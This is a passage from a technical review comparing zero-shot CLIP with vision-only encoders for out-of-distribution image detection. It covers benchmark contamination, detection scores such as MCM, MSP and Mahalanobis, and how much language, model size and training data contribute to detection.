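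Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") as a replacement. It has 5,879 images in 64 outlier classes, and they checked each image themselves. Many of the classes are close to an ID class. For example, networks confuse the Galápagos fur seal with ImageNet's sea lion. The next table gives the FPR95 on NINCO, averaged over the 64 classes, for MSP (or MCM, its zero-shot counterpart) and for the best detection score they tried on each network.

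| Network | Training | MSP or MCM | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | image-text pairs, zero-shot | 79.8% | 79.1% |
| CLIP, large | image-text pairs, zero-shot | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K labels | 72.4% | 62.1% |
| ViT, base | ImageNet-1K labels | 69.5% | 57.1% |
| ViT, base | OpenAI's CLIP, then ImageNet-1K labels | 64.9% | 53.7% |
| ViT, base | ImageNet-21K labels, then ImageNet-1K labels | 51.9% | 27.5% |

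The base CLIP model does worse than a ResNet-50 on these images in every column. The large CLIP model has a small lead over the two networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, but just in the MSP column, and even there its AUROC is about the same as ResNet-50's (81.1% against 81.5%). CLIP pretraining helps a base transformer that is later trained on the ImageNet labels, but much less than pretraining on ImageNet-21K labels does.

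When Bitterwolf and colleagues scored every network with MSP, CLIP-pretrained transformers ranked first on the older, contaminated test sets, but a convolutional network outperformed them on NINCO. Cleaner test data may not be the only reason for the change, since NINCO's outliers are also of different kinds and many are harder.

### Near and far outliers in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues put NINCO and SSB-hard in the near group of their OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in the far group. CLIP clearly beat their ImageNet classifier only on the far group. The DINOv2 probe beat the classifier on both groups, so even beating it on the far group doesn't require text.

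Results for other detectors on the same five outlier sets help show how large CLIP's far-outlier lead is. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) ran MCM on both groups. Zhang and colleagues ran dozens of methods on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The AUROC values were as follows:

| Detector | Near outliers | Far outliers |
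|---|---|---|
| CLIP with MCM | 63.7% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-50 with MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-50 with energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-50 with nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50 with ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

On far outliers, CLIP beats ResNet-50 by five points when ResNet-50 uses MSP, but loses by five when ResNet-50 uses ASH, a method that prunes a network's internal activations before computing an energy score. CLIP's far-outlier lead in these figures therefore depends on comparing it with a classifier that uses MSP, a weak score.

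The near-outlier column needs a correction because Noda and colleagues pooled all near-outlier images, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over the sets. A pooled AUROC is the average of the sets' AUROCs weighted by their number of images, so SSB-hard, which has 49,000 of the roughly 55,000 near outliers, largely determines it. If CLIP's AUROC on NINCO is the 74.9% that Bitterwolf and colleagues found for the base model, its AUROC on SSB-hard must be about 62%. The unweighted average is then about 69%, still well below ResNet-50's 76%.

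SSB-hard is heavily contaminated, so the near group is a less reliable test than its wide use suggests. Noda and colleagues also tried taking outliers and ID images from the same collection. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 500 ID and 500 outlier classes, with close relatives on opposite sides. For example, dalmatians were ID and Great Pyrenees dogs were outliers. MCM's AUROC on this split was 74.3%. The researchers tested no vision-only detector on it, so the result confirms that near outliers are hard for CLIP but does not show that they are harder for CLIP than for other models.

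### Outliers from inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* uses the same idea of a common source and adds much stricter checking. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from ReImageNet, a project whose annotators had re-examined all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and left 2,597 without a class. For each of these images, two trained annotators saw five kinds of evidence:

- a description written by a language model that can read images
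- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the ID classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the ID classes that people often confuse with the original label

A third annotator joined when the first two disagreed. An image entered the benchmark only if the annotators agreed on a specific class for it outside the 1,000 ID classes and saw no ID object in it. One example is an image of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

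Of the 2,597 images, 655 passed. Another 962 showed an ID class, and the annotators could not decide on the remaining 980. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as outside ImageNet, 42% contained an ID object. Earlier benchmarks that relied on class names or quick checks were almost certainly contaminated too.

The next table shows some of the main results. It lists each model's lowest FPR95 and highest AUROC, which may come from different detection scores.

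| Model | Type | Lowest FPR95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K labels only | 80.2% | 74.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K labels | 69.0% | 81.4% |
| DINOv2 | text-free encoder, linear probe | 68.7% | 77.5% |
| DINOv3 | text-free encoder, linear probe | 64.4% | 81.0% |
| CLIP-B/16 | zero-shot | 87.0% | 69.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | zero-shot | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| OpenCLIP-H/14 | zero-shot | 72.5% | 81.1% |
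| SigLIP2-g | zero-shot | 71.8% | 81.0% |

OpenAI's two CLIP models do worse than a ResNet-50 here. OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, which are larger models of CLIP's type, do better than the ResNet-50 and come close to the stronger vision-only models. They match the DINOv3 probe in AUROC. With 655 images, the 95% margin of error on an FPR95 is up to 3.9 points. The gap between SigLIP2-g and the ImageNet-21K transformer could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between SigLIP2-g and CLIP-B/16 is too large for that.

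The detailed results allow an estimate of how much the supervised models gained from their labelled images and wider choice of scores. With MCM, the eight zero-shot models have an average FPR95 of 79.7%, practically the same as the eight supervised models' 78.4% with its counterpart, MSP. When each model uses its best score, the average is 77.8% for the zero-shot models and 69.7% for the supervised ones.

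Most of the gap therefore comes from the choice of scores. For every supervised model, the score with the lowest FPR95 uses feature vectors of ID training images, as Mahalanobis++ does. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not compute these scores for the image encoders of the CLIP-type models. Their results show that a detector with ID images beats one with only the ID names, but not that vision-only encoders separate these outliers better. The zero-shot models could also make better use of text, since they improve greatly when given names for likely outliers.

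The benchmark may put supervised models at a disadvantage, because ImageNet's training images probably contain the same kinds of labelling errors as its validation images. A network trained on Denison barbs labelled as electric rays may accept another Denison barb as in-distribution, whereas zero-shot models were never trained on those labels.

### Detectors that learn to recognize a dataset

Reported results can be much too high for detectors trained on outlier images as well as ID images. In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026), Lee and Kang trained a linear classifier on the features of each of 11 ImageNet networks to separate ID images from outliers, using the five outlier sets of OpenOOD v1.5. Such detectors are commonly trained on half of an outlier set and tested on the other half, which gave an average AUROC of 98.91%. When Lee and Kang instead trained on four of the outlier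 sets and tested on the fifth, the AUROC fell to 91.65%.

A score that uses no outlier data reached 89.13%. Training on outliers therefore appears to add 9.8 points under the common check, but it adds only 2.5 when the detector is tested on a new dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the trained detector fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, while the score that uses no outlier data reached 80.84%.

The reason is geometric. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average feature of ID images to the average feature of outlier set $t$. A linear detector trained on that set can point along $\Delta_t$ itself. One trained on the other sets points along their average direction, which makes an angle $\theta_t$ with $\Delta_t$. The separation it loses is

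$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t),$$

where lengths and angles take the scatter of the features into account, as in Mahalanobis distance. If all outlier sets lay in the same direction from the ID images, the angle would be zero and nothing would be lost. With the networks' full features, the cosine averaged only 0.49, so a detector loses about half its separation on a new outlier set. Across 274 combinations of networks and inputs, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses.

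Lee and Kang traced the small cosine to information about particular classes. Outliers from iNaturalist, for example, are likely to fall near ImageNet's few plant classes, and a detector can learn to reject whatever falls there, but this is useless for patterned surfaces. To test the explanation, they trained detectors on an image's distances to all the class centres, reduced to 13 numbers. With the distances in class order, the AUROC was 11.5 points lower on new outlier sets than on familiar ones. Sorting the distances by size, which hides the class each distance belongs to, reduced the gap to 2.3 points.

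The finding applies to any comparison where one side has many parameters fitted to outlier images, such as a detector that learns how to combine several scores. The same doubt applies to the original Mahalanobis method, which tunes its layer weights on example outliers. The problem does not affect MCM, or MSP, energy and distance scores that are fitted to ID data alone. None of the 11 networks was a zero-shot CLIP model, and the comparisons above by Ming, Bitterwolf and Rozumnyi do not depend on detectors trained on outliers in this way.

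Tuning a single constant is also mostly harmless. When Lee and Kang chose one on a separate validation set, as OpenOOD prescribes, the AUROC was no higher than on new outlier sets. When they chose it on the test set, the AUROC was 0.5 points higher than on new outlier sets. Picking the best of 21 scores after seeing the test results, as in the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* table, is a similar choice and probably inflates the supervised models' results slightly.

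### Tasks other than ImageNet

CLIP's strongest results come from tasks with a short, narrow list of ID classes. Using the same four outlier collections, Ming and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 0.1% for car models, 1.7% for pet breeds and 1.9% for dishes of food, but 32.6% for 100 ImageNet classes. Outliers such as landscapes are very different from car models, and a trained detector does just as well on such tasks. After they fine-tuned CLIP on the food images, MSP had an AUROC of 99.5%, against 99.4% for zero-shot MCM. The zero-shot detector's benefit here is that it saves the work of collecting and labelling images.

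Success on these tasks does not carry over to every subject. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran seven detectors on CLIP with 17 ID sets. Each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. MCM performed close to chance when the ID images were satellite tiles or line drawings. MCM measures how much the best-matching class name stands out from the average, and it hardly stands out for these images because CLIP matches them weakly to all the class names. With bird species as the ID classes, MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, while scoring images by their largest similarity, without a softmax, gave 2%.

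Noda and colleagues found a similar weakness with satellite photographs of buildings and land use, where MCM's AUROC was 52.8%. CLIP classified only about a fifth of the ID images correctly in that test. MCM compares images with class names, so it has little useful information when CLIP cannot match images to those names.

### Where the lead remains

The supplementary results of Rozumnyi and colleagues also cover the older outlier sets. The table below gives the average FPR95 of their eight CLIP-type models with MCM, next to the best result from 21 scores for two supervised networks.

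| Outlier set | CLIP-type models, MCM | ResNet-50, best score | ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21K, best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 41.8% | 31.4% | 1.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 44.9% | 9.8% |
| Textures | 55.3% | 33.7% | 22.3% |
| Places | 58.7% | 64.9% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet-O | 60.8% | 69.2% | 31.9% |
| NINCO | 60.9% | 59.4% | 24.2% |
| Species | 77.8% | 63.7% | 41.6% |
| SSB-hard | 78.2% | 73.1% | 49.9% |

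The CLIP-type models beat ResNet-50 only on Places and ImageNet-O. Places is the most contaminated set, and ImageNet-O's images were chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them with high confidence. Contamination can't fully explain the results, though, because Species is almost as contaminated as Places and ResNet-50 leads there by 14 points. The comparison also disadvantages the CLIP-type models, which are evaluated with one fixed score, while the supervised networks get the best of 21 scores on each set.

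Zero-shot CLIP has an advantage over networks trained only on ImageNet-1K when those networks use MSP and the outliers are far from the ID classes or show scenes. The advantage is more common with large CLIP-type models than with the base model. It shrinks or reverses when the ImageNet-1K networks use a better score, and OpenAI's base model does worse than ResNet-50 on near outliers even when ResNet-50 uses MSP. Zero-shot CLIP has no general advantage over encoders that were pretrained on ImageNet-21K or on web images without text and then given ImageNet's labels.

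CLIP's image encoder has a clearer advantage when it also gets ID labels. The energy probe on the large model clearly beat the fine-tuned transformers on all four sets in the 2022 table, although two of those sets are substantially contaminated. On NINCO, CLIP pretraining still improved on ImageNet-1K training alone but fell far short of ImageNet-21K pretraining. An explanation therefore has to cover how a model given no ID images can roughly match a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million of them, and why CLIP's encoder does better than ImageNet-1K training on some outliers.

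## What language contributes

Captions shape CLIP's image encoder during training, and MCM also uses class names as reference points at test time. A nearest-neighbour score on the image encoder uses no class names, so it benefits from language only through the captions.

Comparing MCM with image-based scores on the same CLIP encoder tests whether the class names help detection. To test whether training on captions helps, CLIP's encoder must be compared with one that was trained without text but is otherwise alike, and the available encoders usually differ in other ways too.

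### Class names against images on one encoder

Adaloglou and colleagues computed many scores with the same encoder, the largest CLIP model (ViT-G, trained on LAION-2B). The table gives AUROC in percent for four pairs of ID and outlier sets. The nearest-neighbour score uses the single closest ID image, and the pseudo-label probe is trained on labels that CLIP assigned.

| Score | Class names | ID images | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet against ImageNet-O | ImageNet against NINCO |
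|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | yes | none | 94.2 | 97.3 | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | no | unlabelled | 87.6 | 98.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Mahalanobis, automatic clusters | no | unlabelled | 72.8 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 80.7 |
| Pseudo-label probe, relative Mahalanobis | yes | unlabelled | 97.1 | 98.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 |
| Mahalanobis | no | labelled | 73.1 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | no | labelled | 96.3 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
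| Linear probe, relative Mahalanobis | no | labelled | 97.3 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

Scoring with class names beats scoring with nearest neighbours by 6.6 points when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. On the other three pairs, the two scores are within a point of each other, and nearest neighbours do better on two. With ImageNet as the ID set, 1,000 class names work about as well as 1.28 million unlabelled images, so using text greatly reduces the ID data needed but doesn't make the detector better than one that ignores text.

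The CIFAR-100 result may reflect how similar the two sets look. Both consist of tiny photographs, and CIFAR-10's cats and trucks resemble CIFAR-100's leopards and pickup trucks. Under the nearest-neighbour score, an outlier can pass as ID if it resembles just one of the 50,000 ID images. The image features hold enough information to tell the sets apart, since the relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses labels but no class names, reaches 96.3% on the same features.

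MCM's 13.1-point gain on Ming and colleagues' hard ten-class task was measured against the plain Mahalanobis distance, which may explain why it is so much larger than these differences. On the CIFAR-100 pair above, MCM scores 21.1 points above that distance, 6.6 above nearest neighbours and 2.1 below the relative Mahalanobis distance. The apparent benefit of language on the same encoder and pair of datasets therefore ranges from large to negative, depending on which visual score is used as the baseline.

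The tasks also differ in that ten names are easier to tell apart than 1,000, so names may really help more when there are fewer classes. Running the relative Mahalanobis distance on the ten-class task would show how much of the 13.1 points comes from the names and how much from the weak baseline.

### Names as a substitute for labels

Class names are more useful when combined with ID images. The pseudo-label probe in the table needs no human labels, yet it comes within 1.1 points of the same probe trained on true labels on all four pairs. A user with unlabelled photographs and a list of classes can therefore use CLIP to label the photographs. This works less well with smaller encoders, whose pseudo-labels contain more errors. On NINCO with the energy score, training on true labels instead of pseudo-labels adds 1.8 points with the largest model and 3.6 points with the base model.

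The pseudo-label probe also beats nearest neighbours by 9.5 points on the CIFAR-100 pair and by about four on the two ImageNet pairs. Both methods use the same unlabelled images, but the probe uses a different formula as well as the class names, so the gain may not come from the names alone. The three Mahalanobis rows without a probe suggest that the formula matters more. Replacing automatic clusters with true classes in the plain Mahalanobis distance adds only 0.3 to 1.6 points, whereas switching from the plain to the relative distance, with the same labels, adds 4.3 to 23.2. Adaloglou and colleagues did not test the relative distance with automatic clusters, which would have separated the two effects.

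Names also introduce a weakness that images don't have, because someone has to choose the words. Tests of CLIP on ImageNet commonly use a list of class names that OpenAI edited by hand, changing "vault" to "vaulted or arched ceiling", for example. In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) replaced the ID prompts with synonyms and paraphrases. The further the new prompts were from the originals in CLIP's text space, the more AUROC tended to fall, with a correlation of about −0.42. Blurring the images or adding most kinds of noise had much less effect.

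### Names when the images change style

Class names help most clearly when the available ID images look different from the test images. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark that varies this difference. In its first part, they randomly split the classes of each of five datasets (textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects) into ID and outlier halves, and averaged results over three splits. Because the ID and outlier images come from the same dataset, a detector cannot succeed by recognising which dataset an image came from.

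In the second part, the ID reference images and the test images come from different visual styles. Both are from DomainNet, which has the same object classes in six styles, including clip art. For example, a detector might use sketches of the ID classes as references when it is tested on photographs of ID and outlier classes.

When the styles matched, the best detector that needed no further training was DINOv2 with nearest neighbours, with an average AUROC of 79.8%. MCM did well on everyday objects but poorly on textures, aerial photographs and car models, whose names CLIP matches to images less reliably. Cappio Borlino and colleagues then stopped using the names and ran nearest neighbours on CLIP's image encoder, which worked much better than MCM.

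When the styles differed, the order reversed, and MCM had the highest AUROC, at 81.7%. DINOv2 reached 72.2%, even with ID images in the five other styles to compare against, and CLIP's image encoder without names did worse than DINOv2. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on the ID images raised its AUROC to 74.8%, and averaging the weights of the fine-tuned and original models raised it to 78.6%.

A photograph of a bicycle may lie far from every sketch of a bicycle because their styles differ, and an image-based score will then rate the photograph as more likely to be out-of-distribution. MCM compares the image with class names such as "bicycle", which have no visual style. It doesn't use the reference images, so its result was identical whichever styles they came from.

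Standard ImageNet tests are poorly suited to showing this strength of names. The ID test images come from the same collection as the ID training images, so an image-based score always has references in the right style. The outliers usually come from other collections, and any difference in style makes them easier for such a score to reject.

Class names do seem to help detect one kind of outlier in those tests, images of scenes. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, Cappio Borlino and colleagues found that MCM was among the best detectors on the two scene collections, SUN and Places, but much weaker on iNaturalist and Textures. Using CLIP's image features without the names hurt detection most on the scenes. They explain that CLIP's shared image-text space easily separates scenes from object names, while words help little in placing textures.

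### Encoders trained without captions

If training on captions made an image encoder better at recognising outliers, CLIP's encoder should beat encoders of the same size trained without text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using base-size vision transformers and ImageNet-1K as the in-distribution set. They scored the text-free encoders with nearest neighbours. For each CLIP-type model, they took the best of four scores, including nearest neighbours, which favoured the CLIP-type models.

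DINOv2 nevertheless performed much better, with an average FPR95 of 29.27% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, against 54.23% for SigLIP, a later model of CLIP's type. The gap to OpenAI's CLIP is smaller, because MCM's published average on the same four sets is 42.7%. The next table breaks that gap down by dataset, giving FPR95 in percent and combining the two scene collections, SUN and Places. The last two rows are from the comparison by Lee and colleagues, discussed below.

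| Detector | Text at test time | iNaturalist | SUN and Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, nearest neighbours | none | 3.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| ImageNet-1K network, nearest neighbours | none | 7.3 | 52.4 | 39.9 | 38.0 |
| CLIP, base, MCM | ID names | 30.9 | 41.1 | 57.8 | 42.7 |
| CLIP, base, MCM with outlier prompts | ID names and outlier prompts | 23.8 | 30.2 | 47.4 | 32.9 |
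| ResNet-50, largest logit | none | 44.3 | 58.6 | 48.9 | 52.6 |

DINOv2 leads MCM by 28 points on iNaturalist and by 22 on Textures, but by less than two on the scene datasets. This agrees with Cappio Borlino and colleagues' finding that text is most useful for rejecting scenes, while a good image encoder with ID images does better on plants and surfaces.

Zhao and colleagues report a far wider gap on two harder sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO, with 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.17% for SigLIP. The SigLIP figure is believable because Adaloglou and colleagues measured 78.2% and 83.1% on these sets for the base CLIP model with MCM, an average of about 81%.

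The DINOv2 figure is much harder to accept. If the average over two sets is 8.9%, the figure for either set can't exceed 17.8%. Yet Müller and Hein, also in 2025, reported 18.4% as a new record on NINCO, and they needed a large network, ImageNet labels and their improved Mahalanobis score to reach it. A base-size encoder with a plain nearest-neighbour score would have had to beat that record with no training on the task. Zhao and colleagues' tables include no results for either set, so the 68-point gap should be treated as weak evidence.

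Another of their experiments does support the direction of the result. They drew 1,000 ID classes from OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs, and used as outliers either 1,000 other random classes or classes closely related to the ID ones. DINOv2 with nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 8.2% on the random classes and 17.2% on the related ones, compared with 23.3% and 45.0% for MCM. DINOv2, the text-free encoder, therefore led by more on the related classes, where one might have expected language to help with finer distinctions.

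Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what each model has to learn. A caption describes an image as a whole, so CLIP can match it correctly while ignoring most of the detail. DINOv2's training on hidden patches forces it to represent detail throughout the image. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm it because the models were also trained on different images. DINOv2's were selected partly for their resemblance to ImageNet.

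### Matching CLIP without any text

Text-free encoders have also caught up on the task where class names helped most in the ViT-G comparison, which has CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as outliers. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 94.3% on this task for a detector that uses neither class names nor labels. MCM on the largest CLIP model had 94.2%. The detector's encoder, the large version of DINOv3, has about a sixth as many parameters as that CLIP model's image encoder.

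The detector, called ReSCOPED, asks whether a feature vector is typical of the ID images around it. It trains a small network on unlabelled ID features to estimate $s(z)$, the direction and rate at which the density of ID features increases most steeply from a point $z$. It then computes

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla_z s(z)\bigr),$$

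where $\kappa$ measures how sharply the density curves. For a standard bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa(z) = d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2/d$. This is close to 1 for nearly all points drawn from the cloud and larger for points far outside it. Real features don't follow such a cloud exactly, so the detector learns which values of $T$ are common among ID images and rejects images with uncommon ones.

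The match with CLIP shows that a detector can perform this well on a near-outlier task without captions in training or class names at test time. The comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, because both the encoder and the score changed. CLIP's own features might do as well with ReSCOPED.

Labels can also take the place of captions. Adaloglou and colleagues trained linear probes on a ConvNext-B, a convolutional network with 88 million parameters trained on ImageNet-21K labels. With the energy score, its AUROC was 95.4% on NINCO and 94.9% on ImageNet-O. The same procedure on the largest CLIP model, about 20 times the size, gave 90.4% and 92.9%. The ImageNet-O comparison is unfair to CLIP, because that set's images come from ImageNet-21K and the smaller network may have trained on them with their labels. But with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as outliers, CLIP scored higher,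 at 96.3% to the ConvNext-B's 93.0%.

### The case for language

Lee and colleagues make the fullest argument that CLIP's advantage comes from language. They reason that a vision-only detector flags images that look unusual compared with the ID images, so it may miss an outlier that looks ordinary but belongs to a different concept. CLIP's training arranges images by meaning, and prompts specify which meanings count as ID, so an image can fail to match the listed concepts even when it looks ordinary.

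They support the argument by measuring similarities between ImageNet images and class names. They report an average similarity of about 0.51 to the correct name and 0.22 to the best-matching wrong name, with only a small fraction of images matching a wrong name better than the right one. These numbers don't fit what others have measured, and the real separation is much narrower. CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3. The base-size CLIP they used also classifies only about 67% of ImageNet images correctly. Since CLIP picks the name with the highest similarity, about a third of the images must match some wrong name best.

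Lee and colleagues also state the advantage as an inequality. Write $D$ for how well a detector performs:

$$D_{\text{CLIP}} \ge \min\{D_{\text{image}},\, D_{\text{text}}\}.$$

Here $D_{\text{image}}$ is the performance of a detector that uses only images, and $D_{\text{text}}$ is the performance of one that uses only text. A text-only detector gives every image the same score, so it performs at chance. The right-hand side is therefore chance performance, and the inequality guarantees only that CLIP does no worse than chance.

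The paper nonetheless concludes that CLIP generally does at least as well as the image-only detector. That conclusion would require the inequality to have a maximum in place of the minimum, which the evidence does not support as a general rule. On NINCO, the largest CLIP model had an AUROC of 83.4% with names and 84.0% with images alone, which satisfies the inequality but contradicts the conclusion.

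The argument then rests on the experiments in the paper's appendix, which use the same four outlier sets as Zhao and colleagues. The base CLIP model had an average FPR95 of 32.9%, compared with 52.6% for the best vision-only model, a ResNet-50 scored by its largest logit. CLIP also led on every set except Textures, where a ResNet-50 scored with ODIN, another logit-based method, did better by 0.4 points.

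Much of CLIP's 20-point lead comes from two features of the comparison. First, CLIP received prompts for outliers, such as "an unrelated object", in addition to the 1,000 ID names. With ID names alone, MCM's published average for the same architecture is 42.7%, so about half of the lead may come from the extra prompts. Second, every vision-only baseline was an ImageNet-1K classifier with a score based on its logits. Zhao and colleagues list an ImageNet-1K network with nearest neighbours at 38.0% and DINOv2 at 29.3%. The DINOv2 result is better than CLIP's, even when CLIP has the outlier prompts.

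These figures come from different research groups, and MCM's results have proved hard to reproduce, so the exact shares are uncertain. The results support a narrower claim than the paper's. CLIP with prompts beats ImageNet-1K classifiers that use logit scores, and it is particularly good at rejecting scenes, where its FPR95 of 30.2% is nine points below DINOv2's.

### The same images with and without captions

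None of these comparisons holds the training images fixed while adding or removing captions. The training method also matters a great deal even without text. Cappio Borlino and colleagues compared several encoders trained only on ImageNet-1K's images. On the part of their benchmark where styles match, SimCLR, an early self-supervised method, had an average AUROC of 53.3%, barely above chance. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached 73.0% without labels, and a transformer of the same size trained on the labels reached 70.5%. The gap of about 20 points between SimCLR and DINO, neither of which uses text, is larger than most of the gaps that people attribute to language.

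The two controlled studies of captions measure classification, not outlier detection. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated why CLIP keeps more of its accuracy than ImageNet classifiers when familiar classes appear in unfamiliar kinds of images. They recovered the original Flickr text for a subset of ImageNet's training images, then trained one model on the captions and another on the labels of the same photographs. Training on captions and using class names at test time each contributed little or nothing to this robustness. The main cause was the greater diversity of CLIP's training images.

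*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois et al., 2022) compared CLIP-style training with self-supervised training on matched images and tested how well the encoders worked on new classification tasks. Captions helped when the dataset was large and the captions described the images consistently. Vague or overly varied captions could make the encoder worse.

Both studies offer only indirect evidence about outlier detection, because recognising a familiar class in a new style is a different task from noticing a new class. The two abilities do tend to go together, though. Across the CLIP models that Adaloglou and colleagues tested, accuracy on the ID classes explained over 92% of the variation in AUROC on each of four benchmarks. If that link also holds when only the captions change, Fang and colleagues' result suggests that the choice of training images matters more for outlier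 detection than their captions do.

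## What model size and the choice of training data contribute

CLIP models are often larger than the ImageNet classifiers they are compared with, and they are trained on far more images. Comparing CLIP models with one another keeps the use of language constant while size and data vary.

### Accuracy and detection across 25 encoders

Adaloglou and colleagues tested 25 encoders, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Some were trained on ImageNet images with labels, some on ImageNet images without labels, and the CLIP models on up to two billion image-text pairs. The researchers kept every encoder frozen. They measured ID accuracy as the share of ID test images classified correctly from their 20 nearest ID training images, and detection as the AUROC of the one-nearest-neighbour score.

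They then calculated R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a linear fit to ID accuracy explains. For the CLIP models, R² was at least 0.92 on all four benchmarks, whatever the architecture. On the CIFAR benchmarks, R² was 0.95 for CLIP models and 0.82 for encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

A more accurate CLIP model is very likely to be a better detector, but accuracy may not be the cause. More accurate models also tend to be larger and to have seen more data, and either could improve both accuracy and detection. Both measures rely on nearest neighbours in the same feature space, so an encoder that places images of one class close together will tend to do well on both. A few very large models at one end of the regression line can also produce a high R² by themselves.

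Results on a related task suggest that ImageNet accuracy reflects an encoder's general quality. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) tests pretrained encoders on finding defects in manufactured objects. An encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet predicted its success with an R² of 0.91, although the task doesn't involve classifying images into ImageNet's classes.

### Four sizes of CLIP

Adaloglou and colleagues also ran class-name scoring (MCM) on four CLIP models of increasing size, with ImageNet-1K as the ID set. The table gives AUROC in percent for MCM and for a linear probe with the energy score, which does not use the text encoder.

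| Image encoder | Pretraining set | NINCO, class names | NINCO, linear probe | iNaturalist, class names | SUN, class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 72.44 | 79.23 | 89.55 | 91.93 |
| ViT-L | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 78.47 | 86.32 | 90.99 | 93.91 |
| ViT-H | LAION-2B, 2.3 billion pairs | 82.99 | 89.79 | 90.45 | 91.50 |
| ViT-G | LAION-2B, 2.3 billion pairs | 83.38 | 90.40 | 90.55 | 92.75 |

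On NINCO, class-name scoring improves by 10.9 points from the smallest model, ViT-B, to the largest, ViT-G. Two of the three steps between them keep the pretraining set the same, and each makes the image encoder roughly three times as large. Going from ViT-B to ViT-L adds 6.0 points and going from ViT-H to ViT-G adds 0.4, so size alone seems to help a good deal among the smaller models and very little among the largest. The pretraining set changes between ViT-L and ViT-H, so the 4.5 points gained there could come from size, data or both.

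The linear probe shows a similar pattern, with gains of 7.1, 3.5 and 0.6 points. Larger CLIP models usually have larger text encoders too, but the probe's results show that much of the improvement is in the image features.

On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the set of mislabelled ImageNet images, the highest AUROC rose by 3.6 points from OpenAI's base model to its large one. It rose by a further 8.4 points from that large model to OpenCLIP's ViT-H, which differs in both size and training data.

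The far outliers show no such steady rise. From ViT-L to ViT-H, the FPR95 of class-name scoring worsened from 48.3% to 60.4% on iNaturalist and from 29.8% to 42.9% on SUN. ViT-H is larger, was trained on more data and classifies ImageNet more accurately, so none of these guarantees better detection. With the linear probe, FPR95 improved over the same step, from 8.7% to 6.5% on iNaturalist and from 41.4% to 32.4% on SUN. This suggests that the problem lay in how well ViT-H matched images to class names, rather than in its image features.

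The choice of score can also matter less with a larger encoder. Barkley and colleagues compared their ReSCOPED detector with a label-free Mahalanobis score on three sizes of DINOv3, using 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and NINCO and SSB-hard as outliers. The average AUROC gap between the two scores was 9.3 points for the small encoder, 3.7 for the base and 0.5 for the large. The choice of score may therefore affect comparisons between small encoders more than comparisons between large ones.

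### One architecture, several training sets

To remove the effect of size, Adaloglou and colleagues compared only ViT-B/16 encoders. The pretraining sets were ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K, OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs and LAION-2B, and the training methods were CLIP's, ordinary supervised training on labels and several kinds of self-supervision. They scored each encoder by one-nearest-neighbour similarity, with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, and vice versa. They chose CIFAR to test how well the features transfer to new data.

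The ranking of the encoders changed with the ID set. LAION-2B did not give the best encoder, even though it was by far the largest pretraining set. Adaloglou and colleagues attribute this to a base-size network being too small to benefit fully from two billion pairs. If so, the effects of size and data cannot simply be added together, because the value of more data depends on having a large enough model.

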